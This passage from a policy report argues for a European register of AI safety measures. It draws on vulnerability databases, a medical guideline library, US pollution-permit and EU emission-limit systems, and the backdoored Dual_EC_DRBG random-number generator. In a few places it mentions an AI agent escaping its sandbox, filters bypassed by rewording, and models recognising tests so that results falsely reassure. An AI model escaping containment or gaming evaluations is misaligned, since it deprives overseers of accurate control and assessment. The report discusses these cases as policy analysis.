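| February 2024 | The contract lapses and enrichment almost stops | The backlog begins |
| Start of June 2024 | A new contract is in place, but the analysts are still in training | About 13,000 |
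| End of September 2024 | NIST misses its public deadline for clearing the backlog | Still growing |
| End of 2025 | NIST has announced no new deadline | Over 27,000 |
| April 2026 | NIST moves its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category | No longer in the queue |

NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor, because a larger company had bought the original one in January 2021, making it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. They didn't have a replacement until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November. CISA had also stopped contributing to the database, after paying nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the budget. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leadership transferred funds only after enrichment had been at a standstill for more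 than a month.

The September deadline was never realistic. To meet it, the analysts would have had to process about 6,200 records a month, but they have never managed more than 5,000. The inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have reached only 5,300.

Then the number of flaws rose much faster than anyone had planned for. NIST (2026) reports that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263 percent since 2020. In May 2026 the inspectors projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that it had passed 67,000 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a full-year forecast of 96,000 and attributes much of the growth to AI-assisted research. By 18 November the count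 was above 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could enrich about two in five of these.

NIST no longer tries to enrich every record in its National Vulnerability Database. Since April 2026 it has prioritised certain groups, such as flaws that attackers are known to be using. It still lists the rest, but labels them "lowest priority", and users can email a request for a particular record to be enriched. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

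This is a sensible way to ration scarce time, and the accurate labels are an improvement, but NIST took two years to make these changes. In the meantime, even urgent cases were delayed. The inspectors looked at 226 flaws that CISA had identified as in use by attackers between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to add the details for 34 percent of them. The inspectors chose the one-day standard themselves, and it is strict, but federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws.

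NIST also repeated work that others had done. CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. NIST wouldn't use CISA's results until March 2025, because its own system couldn't show where information had come from. The AI Office could avoid this problem by recording a source for every field in an entry. It could then import an assessment from, say, a national AI security institute and credit the institute for it.

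The inspectors had their own specialists score the severity of 69 flaws, with two people working separately on each. The pairs gave identical answers for only 8 flaws, or 12 percent. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because a match required the same answer to all eight questions behind a score. If the questions were independent, two people who agreed on each one 77 percent of the time would match on all eight about 12 percent of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and that somebody double-checks every score, but it has agreed to stop routinely scoring flaws that already have a score.

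In the inspectors' survey of cybersecurity professionals, 75 percent of respondents said they relied on the database less than before the backlog, though 80 percent still thought it offered information they couldn't get elsewhere. The inspectors surveyed people who had signed a letter of complaint, so the 75 percent probably overstates the loss of confidence among users generally. NIST made matters worse by publishing wrong figures for the size of the queue on a public dashboard from at least March to July 2025.

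The agency's lawyers called the inspectors' report unfair and incomplete, and listed several laws that they said oblige NIST to do this work. But they acknowledged that no single statute explicitly requires the database. So nobody outside NIST had decided how quickly it had to process a record or what it should do first, and NIST itself had no strategic plan for the database.

A register of AI safety measures would have perhaps a hundred entries, so the number of records is the least relevant factor. The number of submissions could still be a problem. If AI can find software flaws faster than officials can describe them, it can also help companies and researchers write evidence files faster than the AI Office can read them.

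### One funder for the world's list of flaws

The CVE list has kept up with the volume better than the NVD, but in April 2025 it nearly stopped. MITRE's $57.8 million contract with CISA was about to expire, and MITRE said it would add no new flaws to the list after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract hours before it expired, and The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026.

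On the day of the extension, some members of the programme's board announced plans for a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, because they had long worried about relying on a single government sponsor (Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025)). Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme at about the same time, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

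The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, but it would have been only a partial substitute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the database uses CVE identifiers, so it would lose the common names it depends on if the Americans stopped issuing them. The Institute wants other countries to help pay for a shared international catalogue.

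As of late 2026, the immediate danger has passed. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated their contract, and the programme appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to sources quoted in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). A planned amendment to the annual defence bill would write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have warned that fixed rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). This is a reasonable concern about detailed rules, but a law could guarantee that the list exists and is funded without specifying the format of each record.

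CISA argues that the programme shouldn't be handed to a private body, because such a body would face conflicts of interest. It now promises a "Quality Era", and the critics Starks interviewed want proof. One said that a large and growing share of new records lacks a product name that software can read. Another said that CISA could already measure much of what it means by quality but doesn't publish the figures. In November MITRE acknowledged that 87 percent of its recent records had inaccurate publication times, because of an old system it plans to retire in 2027 (Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Such an error would be serious in a register where providers rely on dates to tell which version of an entry applied when they ran a test.

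The NVD's future is less settled. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise it (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In reply, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the whole system, of which the database is one part (*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*).

### A medical library that closed in 2018

The National Guideline Clearinghouse closed without being rescued. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US health department, opened it in the late 1990s. It published summaries of medical guidelines written by others, in a standard format, so that a doctor could compare what three medical societies advised about asthma without reading three long documents. By the time it closed, it had well over a thousand summaries.

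A guideline had to meet several conditions to get in:

- It came from an organisation such as a medical society or public agency, not from an individual doctor.
- Its authors had systematically reviewed the evidence and, under stricter rules from 2014, could document this and had weighed benefits against harms.
- The public could get the full text in English.
- Somebody had written, reviewed or revised it within the past five years.

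The stricter rules addressed a real weakness in the guidelines. In 2012, Kung and colleagues had checked 114 guidelines from the clearinghouse against 18 standards for trustworthy guidelines, and the median guideline met only eight.

The five-year rule removed old advice automatically. A guideline's authors had to show that they still stood by it, so the clearinghouse's staff didn't have to prove it wrong. This saved a lot of work, but five years is a long time in a fast-moving speciality.

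On 16 July 2018 the agency took the website down because its funding had run out. The Daily Beast reported shortly before the closure that the site cost about $1.2 million a year and had about 200,000 visitors a month. ECRI, the non-profit that had run it under contract, opened its own successor a few months later.

The collection closed even though thousands of people used it every day. They used it for free, and no law required anyone to keep it going. The quality of the collection had little to do with the closure. An AI safety register would be in a weaker position because it would have far fewer readers, and a few powerful companies might welcome its closure.

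### How fast medical advice goes out of date

In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues published the best-known study of how quickly clinical guidelines go out of date. They took 17 guidelines that one US agency had issued in the 1990s, asked experts whether new findings had made them outdated, and searched for new evidence. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about one. They estimated that one in ten such guidelines was out of date after 3.6 years and half were after 5.8 years, and recommended a check every three years.

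A guideline can need an update because of only a few of its many recommendations, so a 2014 study by Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 individual recommendations from Spanish guidelines. About 8 percent were out of date after one year and 22 percent after four. This is a good reason to date every entry in a register separately, since readers couldn't tell from a single date for the whole list which entries were out of date.

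Some advice is already out of date when it is published. Shojania and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews in 2007 and found that important new evidence existed for 7 percent of them by the day of publication. Reviewers have to stop searching for evidence months before publication so that they can write, check and publish the review.

Weakly supported advice is also less likely to last. Neuman and colleagues checked what happened to 619 strong recommendations from American heart guidelines in the next edition. The new edition kept 80 percent, downgraded or reversed 9 percent, and omitted 11 percent. It kept about 91 percent of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, but only 74 percent of those based on opinion. Some of the omitted recommendations may have been correct but too obvious to repeat, so the figures may somewhat exaggerate how much advice was wrong.

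The certainty grades that medicine uses could therefore also help set review dates. An entry with very weak evidence should come up for review sooner than a well-tested one, even if both deal with the same risk. In AI, this would mean short review intervals for most entries.

NICE, the English guideline body, has moved part of its work to continuous updating. In March 2021 it merged its separate COVID-19 treatment guidelines into one, then revised individual recommendations as trial results came out. NICE also prints a year beside each recommendation, with a second year if it has amended the wording, so readers can see how old the advice is.

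Continuous updating takes a lot of work because somebody has to keep searching even when nothing new appears. Elliott and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a systematic review should be updated continuously when people need the answer for important decisions, the present evidence is uncertain, and new research is likely to change the conclusion. All three conditions apply to a test of whether AI models can help make biological weapons. They apply much less to the encryption of stored files, where new research rarely changes the advice.

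### America's clearinghouse of pollution controls

The closest existing match to the proposed register is probably the US Environmental Protection Agency's RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse, which records the pollution controls that regulators have required at individual plants. EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)* explains the three legal standards in the name. In areas that fail to meet air-quality limits, existing plants need "reasonably available" controls (RACT) and large new plants must achieve the lowest feasible emissions (LAER). In areas with cleaner air, large new plants need the "best available" controls (BACT).

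Suppose a company wants to build a gas-fired power station in an area with clean air. It needs a permit from the state or local agency, which decides case by case what the best available control is. An official can search the clearinghouse for similar power stations to see which equipment and emission limits other agencies have chosen. Once the agency has issued the permit, it is supposed to add its decision to the clearinghouse within 30 days.

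Many agencies don't report all their permits to the clearinghouse. In 2012 EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the clearinghouse contained about half of the permits issued (GAO, *EPA Needs Better Information on New Source Review Permits*, 2012). Brown, Herbert and Wittenberg found 1,845 permits there for 2002 to 2014, and many state agencies told them that this was less than a quarter of the total (*Strong opinions, shaky data in arguments over permitting*, 2015). The clearinghouse had 59 permits from Wisconsin, about 39 percent of the 153 major permits in the state's own database. The estimates vary so widely because nobody has a complete national list to compare with.

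Federal law requires states to report permits only for plants in areas that fail to meet air-quality limits. EPA's regional offices often ask for the rest in agreements linked to grants, and could in theory withhold money from a state that doesn't comply. But state budgets were shrinking, and officials told GAO that data entry wasn't always a priority. Some states wait to report until they have a permit they consider noteworthy, which leaves the collection incomplete and skewed toward unusual decisions.

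The Obama administration still cited clearinghouse data in a budget request to show that agencies had issued almost 85 percent of permits within the legal time limit, based on 189 permits. According to the clearinghouse, Ohio's permits took 470 days on average, but the state said it issued 95 percent of its permits within 180 days. Both could be true, since most of Ohio's permits are for small sources of pollution that seldom appear in the clearinghouse. The federal average alone would therefore mislead readers about how long Ohio usually takes to issue a permit.

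Even when agencies did report a permit, its entry could become misleading. State and local officials complained in 2019 that they couldn't change an entry once they had saved it (Mongoven, 2019, *Suggestions for RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse Improvement*). If a company added a boiler during construction, or the agency later changed an emission limit, the entry still showed what the agency had originally permitted, which wasn't necessarily what the company had built.

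The officials also wanted to enter actual test results. A plant might emit far less than its permit allowed, which would be a reason to set a tighter limit for the next plant, but without the test results the next agency would see only the permitted figure. An AI register also needs to distinguish plans from results, because a reader learns much less from a provider's plan to test for sabotage than from the results of the test, and less still if the provider changed the method halfway through.

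EPA has since dealt with some of these complaints. Search results now show the date of each entry's last update and link to the permit where it is available. A field also records whether anyone has confirmed that the company built the plant as permitted. The officials had also asked for fewer fields, but an exported record can have up to 72. Each extra field gives a busy agency another reason to put off filling in an entry.

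The AI Office would have fewer organisations to follow up with, but this is less of an advantage than it seems. EPA deals with only 50 states and some local agencies, all of them public bodies, and still obtained at most half of the permits.

### How quickly AI entries would age

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a sense of how fast the AI systems covered by the register are improving. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

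The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter suggested a review every two years. That is short by the standards of EU pollution control, where a cycle can take about eight years, but AI models could improve a great deal in two years. The best public models can now handle tasks of about 27 hours, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would grow roughly 100-fold by the next review, to some 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

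The result depends heavily on the rate. METR put the horizon at about one hour in March 2025, and growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much difference a few weeks make:

| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
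| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 50 times |
| 3 years, as Shekelle and colleagues advised for medicine | 1,000 times | 380 times |

Neither column shows how fast safety measures go out of date. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work alone a hundred times longer isn't a hundred times better at helping a novice grow a virus and doesn't get past a filter a hundred times more often. Two years is also a long time to extrapolate a trend, and METR finds the newest models harder to measure.

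Measures go out of date for different reasons. Strong encryption protects a model's files equally well whether the model can work unaided for an hour or a month, although a more capable model is more valuable to steal. A set of test questions can be useful for a year and then become worthless in a week because a new model answers all of them or somebody posts the answers online. An escape like the OpenAI agent's can make an entry on sandboxing out of date in a day.

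The horizon is still a useful warning about measures whose value depends directly on what models can do. A test built from tasks that take a skilled person ten hours can separate a strong model from a weak one today, but if the trend holds, the best models will probably find most of those tasks easy within a year. The intervals below are suggestions that follow from such differences:

| Measure | What would put the entry out of date | Regular review |
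|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | A credible attack on the cipher or hardware | Every year |
| Content filter | New ways of wording dangerous requests | Every 3 months |
| Fixed set of hacking tasks | Near-perfect scores, or tasks that leak into training data | Every 3 months, and after each major model release |
| Uplift study with novices | Models much stronger than the one in the study | Every 6 months |
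| Sandboxing of agents | An escape, or agents with new tools | Every 3 months |
| Procedure for reporting incidents | A change in the law, or repeated delays | Every 2 years |

### What upkeep would require

A duty to report would have to cover whatever makes an entry obsolete. Signatories of the Code already report serious incidents, but a company can stop using a recognised test because every new model passes it, and the Office may not hear about this for months. The Office could send each provider the same short list of questions every three months: which recognised measures it used, whether any of them failed, and which ones it has abandoned and why. It could use its legal powers to put the same questions to companies that haven't signed the Code.

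Researchers outside the companies have no such duty, and the Office can't create one. They are more likely to report a broken test if the form is short and they get an answer by a fixed date. The FDA sets such a date for answering people who propose a standard. The register should also show how many providers have answered the latest questions. Users of the EPA's register couldn't easily tell whether a control was missing because nobody had required it or because nobody had reported it.

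Keeping the register up to date need not take many staff. Suppose it has 100 entries, of which 40 need a review every three months and 60 need one once a year. That makes 220 reviews a year. If each takes four working days, the Office would need 880 days of work a year, or about four full-time staff. These numbers are guesses and leave out new submissions, but four people would be a ninth of the 36 who worked in the Office's evaluation unit in the summer. AI tools could save time by searching for new papers and attacks, but the weak results of AI models as judges of safety research are a reason to leave the decisions to people.

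The four posts need their own multi-year budget. NIST's analysts were on a general support contract and also had to answer emails and help with another programme, so the queue grew whenever somebody else needed them. The Office will be tempted to divert the register's staff in the same way during its first big enforcement case. It should also agree in advance who would take over the register, and let anyone download and reuse the public part, so that a budget cut couldn't make the whole collection disappear, as happened to the medical guidelines.

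Each entry needs a date on which recognition ends unless somebody renews it. For a measure that changes quickly, such as a content filter, the entry could change to "review overdue" on the day it misses its review and lose its recognised status three months later. Readers would then see a warning instead of an empty list during a short staffing gap, and providers wouldn't end up relying on tests that nobody had looked at for two years if the gap were long. Encryption and other measures that change slowly could have a year's grace.

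If the Office withdraws an entry because a better method exists, providers in the middle of an evaluation need a few weeks to finish it. If the old method has stopped working, they shouldn't get that time, because a test that a model has learned to recognise, for example, may give false reassurance. In both cases the old version should stay in the register, with its dates and the reason for the change, so that an official examining a model released in March can read the entry as it stood then.

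## Does official listing change what companies do, and what happens when an entry is wrong?

An up-to-date entry is of little use if providers ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it and it turns out to be wrong. How closely they follow it depends partly on its legal effect, which can range from none at all to a limit that companies must meet:

| Effect | What a company has to do | Example | If the entry is wrong |
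|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nothing | MIT's database of mitigations | Companies can ignore it |
| Comply or explain | Use the measure or justify an alternative | The security appendix of the Code | A company can explain why it did something else |
| Presumption of conformity | Nothing, but following the listing counts as obeying the law | European standards such as EN 18286 | The authority has to prove in each case that the standard isn't enough |
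| Binding limit | Meet it by a deadline | Pollution limits in EU factory permits | Everyone has to follow it until officials change it |

Formally, an entry in the proposed AI register would only provide information. But because of Article 55, a provider that ignored a listed test could expect the AI Office to ask why, so in practice it would have to run the test or explain why it hadn't.

An American list of software flaws binds federal agencies but only informs everyone else, so comparing how the two groups respond gives some idea of how much a legal duty adds to the effect of listing.

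### America's list of exploited flaws

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in November 2021 to show which software flaws to fix first. At the time, attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of publicly known flaws. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, requires each listed flaw to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer. If CISA doubts a report of an attack, it makes an internal note and waits for better evidence. Otherwise it aims to list the flaw within 24 hours. The catalogue had 1,814 entries on 5 December 2026, according to *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* on the tracking site 0dayNews.

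CISA can work this quickly because it mainly has to establish whether an attack happened. The AI Office would have to judge whether a measure works, which takes much longer.

Civilian federal agencies must act on a listing. The 2021 directive normally gave them two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. An agency that couldn't install the fix had to take the affected system off its network, and CISA granted no waivers. But the agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline and only had to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

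Two weeks was often too long. By CISA's own count, attackers had used 42 percent of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. In June 2026 the agency replaced the directive, warning that AI may further shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attack (CISA (2026) announced the change). The new deadlines are 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the system's next upgrade, as 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, explains. They depend on four things:

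- whether attackers can reach the system from the internet;
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue;
- whether attackers can automate the whole attack;
- whether a successful attack gives them partial or full control.

For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix was installed. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Some earlier deadlines were already very short. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until that Thursday.

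The rules also affect companies that they don't formally bind. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that insurers may use the three-day deadline as a benchmark. An AI register could also affect companies it doesn't bind if, for example, a hospital would buy an AI product only if the company behind the model used recognised measures.

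### Whether listing speeds up repairs

CISA's own figures suggest that listing a flaw gets it fixed sooner. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that organisations fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster if the flaw was on an internet-facing system. Federal agencies reduced the share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more by 72 percent. The reduction was 31 percent among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service.

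Both groups could read the catalogue, but only the federal agencies had to obey it, so the duty may explain much of the difference. The groups also differ in other ways, such as budgets and starting points, and CISA was judging its own programme. The Record reported an official's statement that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on the internet fell by 79 percent in a year, but that is also a self-assessment, and it has no comparison group.

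The most detailed study comes from Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations, which could detect about a fifth of the listed flaws. Organisations took 174 days to fix half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones.

Much of this gap reflects differences in severity. Nearly 60 percent of listed flaws were critical, the highest of four grades, compared with 30 percent of unlisted flaws. Organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when they were listed, and flaws in the next grade 1.8 times as fast. Listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

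Even the comparison within one grade doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Attackers have used every flaw in the catalogue, so a company may fix one quickly because it has read about the attacks rather than because the flaw is listed. Edwards found that organisations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, which suggests that the threat matters a lot.

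Many fixes also existed long before the listing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compares dates for 455 flaws. For 307 of them, the first evidence of a fix came before the first evidence of an attack, by a median of 188 days. In most cases, that first evidence of an attack was the listing itself, so a company that routinely installs updates would have fixed many of these flaws months before they were listed.

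A better way to measure the effect of a duty is to compare how organisations with and without one handle the same listed flaws. Edwards found that federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than others to meet CISA's deadlines, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 54 percent of the time and other organisations 34 percent. Size probably explains some of the difference, because agencies tend to be large and Edwards also found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. The duty probably helped, but agencies still missed the one-week deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws.

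Federal agencies had seven days to fix a security flaw that spies had used. Tenable, which sells tools for finding such flaws, found that government-sector organisations took 116 days on average to fix it. That sector may include state and local bodies without a deadline, so the figure doesn't show how long federal agencies took.

Results across all organisations have recently worsened. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual report on data breaches, studied more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, they completely fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The repair data came from Qualys, another seller of security software (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys and Bitsight observe different organisations in different ways, so the 43 days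 and Edwards's 174 days aren't comparable. But the decline in Verizon's figures suggests that a list can't make up for a shortage of staff when the number of urgent flaws grows.

Academic research without a product to sell also gives reason for caution. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) examined 18 years of data on medium and large American organisations. Some did not install an update even after news that it fixed a severe flaw. The amount of work involved mattered, for example whether the new version was a small change or a major overhaul.

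For an AI register, this suggests that an entry that places no duty on companies would still lead to some adoption, mostly of cheap measures. Providers of frontier models have far more money and engineers than a typical local government, but an uplift study also costs far more than a software update. If the Office wants companies to use an expensive test, it will probably have to ask each company whether it has done so.

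Readers may also misuse the list. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, complains in *KEVology*, a report written for a security vendor, that people often treat the list as a checklist when they should use it to set priorities. One security executive quoted by Mascellino asks who will make sure agencies really assess their risks under the new directive, since CISA has lost staff and money.

### How a pollution limit reaches a factory

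EU pollution law gives a list much stronger legal force. Large plants such as steelworks and refineries need a permit, and the limits in the permit must be based on the "best available techniques" for their industry. Under the legal definition given by EU-BRITE, which prepares the reference documents, the "best" technique is the one that most effectively protects the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if plants in that industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody in the EU does so yet.

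A limit reaches an individual plant in four steps:

1. EU-BRITE sets up a working group of national officials, industry experts and environmental groups, and collects data from plants on their techniques and emissions.
2. The group discusses drafts and tries to agree on the emission levels that a plant using the best techniques can achieve.
3. A committee of member states votes on the conclusions, and the Commission publishes them in the Official Journal as a binding decision.
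4. Local or national authorities have four years to update the permits and make sure that existing plants comply.

The agreed level is usually a range, because even similar plants differ. Suppose the conclusions for a type of furnace allow between 100 and 300 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of waste gas. Under the old rules, an authority could write 300 into the permit, and the Commission found that authorities usually chose the lenient end. The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) explains that, since the 2024 revision, authorities have to consider the whole range and whether the plant could meet a stricter figure. A plant can still get a weaker limit if its location or technical characteristics would make the normal one disproportionately expensive.

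This process is slow. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, calculates that plants have to comply with the resulting conclusions an average of 12.2 years after the date of the plant data. Plants get up to four of those years to adapt. An old limit can still be useful for a blast furnace, which may run for decades, but 12-year-old data on AI models would be older than the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

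The Commission estimates that emissions of several air pollutants from large plants fell by between 40 and 75 percent over about 15 years. Its 2020 evaluation concluded that the law had substantially reduced air pollution, but had done less for water and little to save energy and materials. It is harder to tell how much of the drop the limits caused, because power companies were also closing coal plants and paying for their carbon emissions. No comparable group of European plants was exempt from the rules, so researchers can't compare regulated and exempt plants as they can compare federal agencies with everyone else.

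### Whether lists freeze practice

Critics of official lists worry that companies will stop looking for better methods once they have an approved one. EU pollution law guards against this mainly by limiting emissions. The conclusions describe techniques, but a permit doesn't force a plant to use a particular one, so the plant can try a better one as long as its emissions stay within the limit.

The law also covers emerging techniques, which are promising but not yet used on an industrial scale. Anyone can propose one by asking EU-BRITE for a standard form. Under the European Union's revised directive, the conclusions can include indicative environmental performance levels for emerging techniques, while the levels for established techniques are binding. An authority can exempt a plant from some limits for up to 30 months while the plant tests an emerging technique. If a plant commits to the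 stricter emission levels of an emerging technique, the authority can give it six years to meet them instead of four.

The revision also created INCITE, an innovation centre in Seville that collects information on new techniques and assesses how close they are to industrial use. Its findings are meant to reach EU-BRITE earlier than they would through the normal review. The centre opened in 2024, and one review cycle takes about eight years, so it is too early to tell whether the centre has this effect.

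The European Environmental Bureau doubts that the process favours innovators. It says established industry associations, which have to represent slow companies as well as fast ones, sideline the firms with the best technology. It also objects to ranges whose upper end is three or more times the lower end. The Bureau isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter limits. But its complaint is plausible, because an association can protect its weakest members without opposing a limit, by arguing for a wider range.

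An AI register would be more likely to lock companies into the listed methods than a register that sets emission limits. Its entries have to describe methods, and a company with a different method can't use a meter reading to prove that it works.

The Code deals with this in recital (f), which credits providers that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means. The recital also says that it takes more effort and innovation to build precise safeguards, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons but not ordinary biomedical research. As Samwald and colleagues worded it, the recital doesn't say who decides whether two outcomes are equal. Its sentence on efficiency credits only more efficient alternatives, so it doesn't cover a safer method that costs more, although a regulator might most want to see that method.

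The AI Office could make the recital usable by stating in each entry the result that an alternative has to match. The entry for a content filter, for instance, could state what share of a given team's attacks an alternative has to stop. A provider with a new kind of safeguard could then hire a similar team and compare the results.

Companies also can't assume that a common practice is good enough. An American court made this point in 1932 in a case about the tug *T.J. Hooper* and its companion. In March 1928 the two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The crews of other tugs had heard a radio warning and taken shelter. The *Hooper* and its companion had no working radio receivers, which hardly any tug owners supplied at the time.

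Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide which precautions are necessary. A radio receiver was cheap and could have saved the barges.

The ruling doesn't bind European courts or the AI Office, but the Code similarly treats the state of the art as going beyond what providers accept among themselves. A register would also make such a case easier to prove. The barge owners had to show that suitable radios existed, whereas somebody suing an AI company could point to an entry that described the missing safeguard, its cost and the date the Office recognised it. A company that had used every recognised measure would have a better defence, but not a complete one if it had known that one of those measures no longer worked.

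### The random-number generator that NIST listed

The best-known example of a harmful entry comes from cryptography. In 2006 NIST published a recommendation with four methods for generating random numbers. Computers use these numbers to create secret keys for encryption, and anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted messages. One of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones.

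The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on a curve. Points on this curve can be multiplied by whole numbers. The generator calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of the result. It then calculates *sP* and turns the result into its next secret number.

The weakness is that *P* is itself a multiple of *Q*, so that *P* = *dQ* for some number *d*. Working out *d* from the two points would take far too long. But whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated one point from the other. That person could then attack the generator as follows:

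1. Look at one block of output and try all the possibilities for the missing digits, about 65,000 of them, to recover *sQ*.
2. Multiply *sQ* by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*, the result reveals the generator's next secret number.
3. Use that number to calculate everything the generator will produce from then on.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of having kept *d*, but NIST's document didn't explain where the points came from, so nobody could rule out that someone had. Cryptographers had other reasons to dislike the method. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had already found that its output wasn't quite random. NIST's document described how users could create their own points, but a company seeking federal certification for a product with this generator had to use the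 official ones.

NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG on its list for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method. In April 2014, it removed the method from its draft revision and told users to switch to one of the other three. It published the final revision in June 2015.

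Most products had used one of the alternatives, which limited the damage. But the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that included setting this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

Juniper Networks used the generator in firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced this *Q* with another, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper disclosed the change only in December 2015. An entry can therefore cause harm even if the body that listed it acted in good faith and the original author never exploits the weakness.

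NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review what had gone wrong. In reports published in July 2014, they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. They also recommended that NIST develop its standards more openly, record how it reached its decisions, and work more closely with cryptographers outside government.

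The AI Office could easily end up in NIST's position. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST relied on the NSA's expertise. The Office will rely on providers in the same way, because they know their models best and run most of the tests. Its small evaluation unit will often have to decide whether to believe a company that has hundreds of researchers and a commercial interest in the outcome.

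### Safeguards for the AI register

NIST didn't have to answer Shumow and Ferguson. The AI Office should have to publish its reasons for recognising a measure, along with the main objections and its replies. It should also answer any serious new objection by a fixed date, and give vetted readers any details too sensitive to publish.

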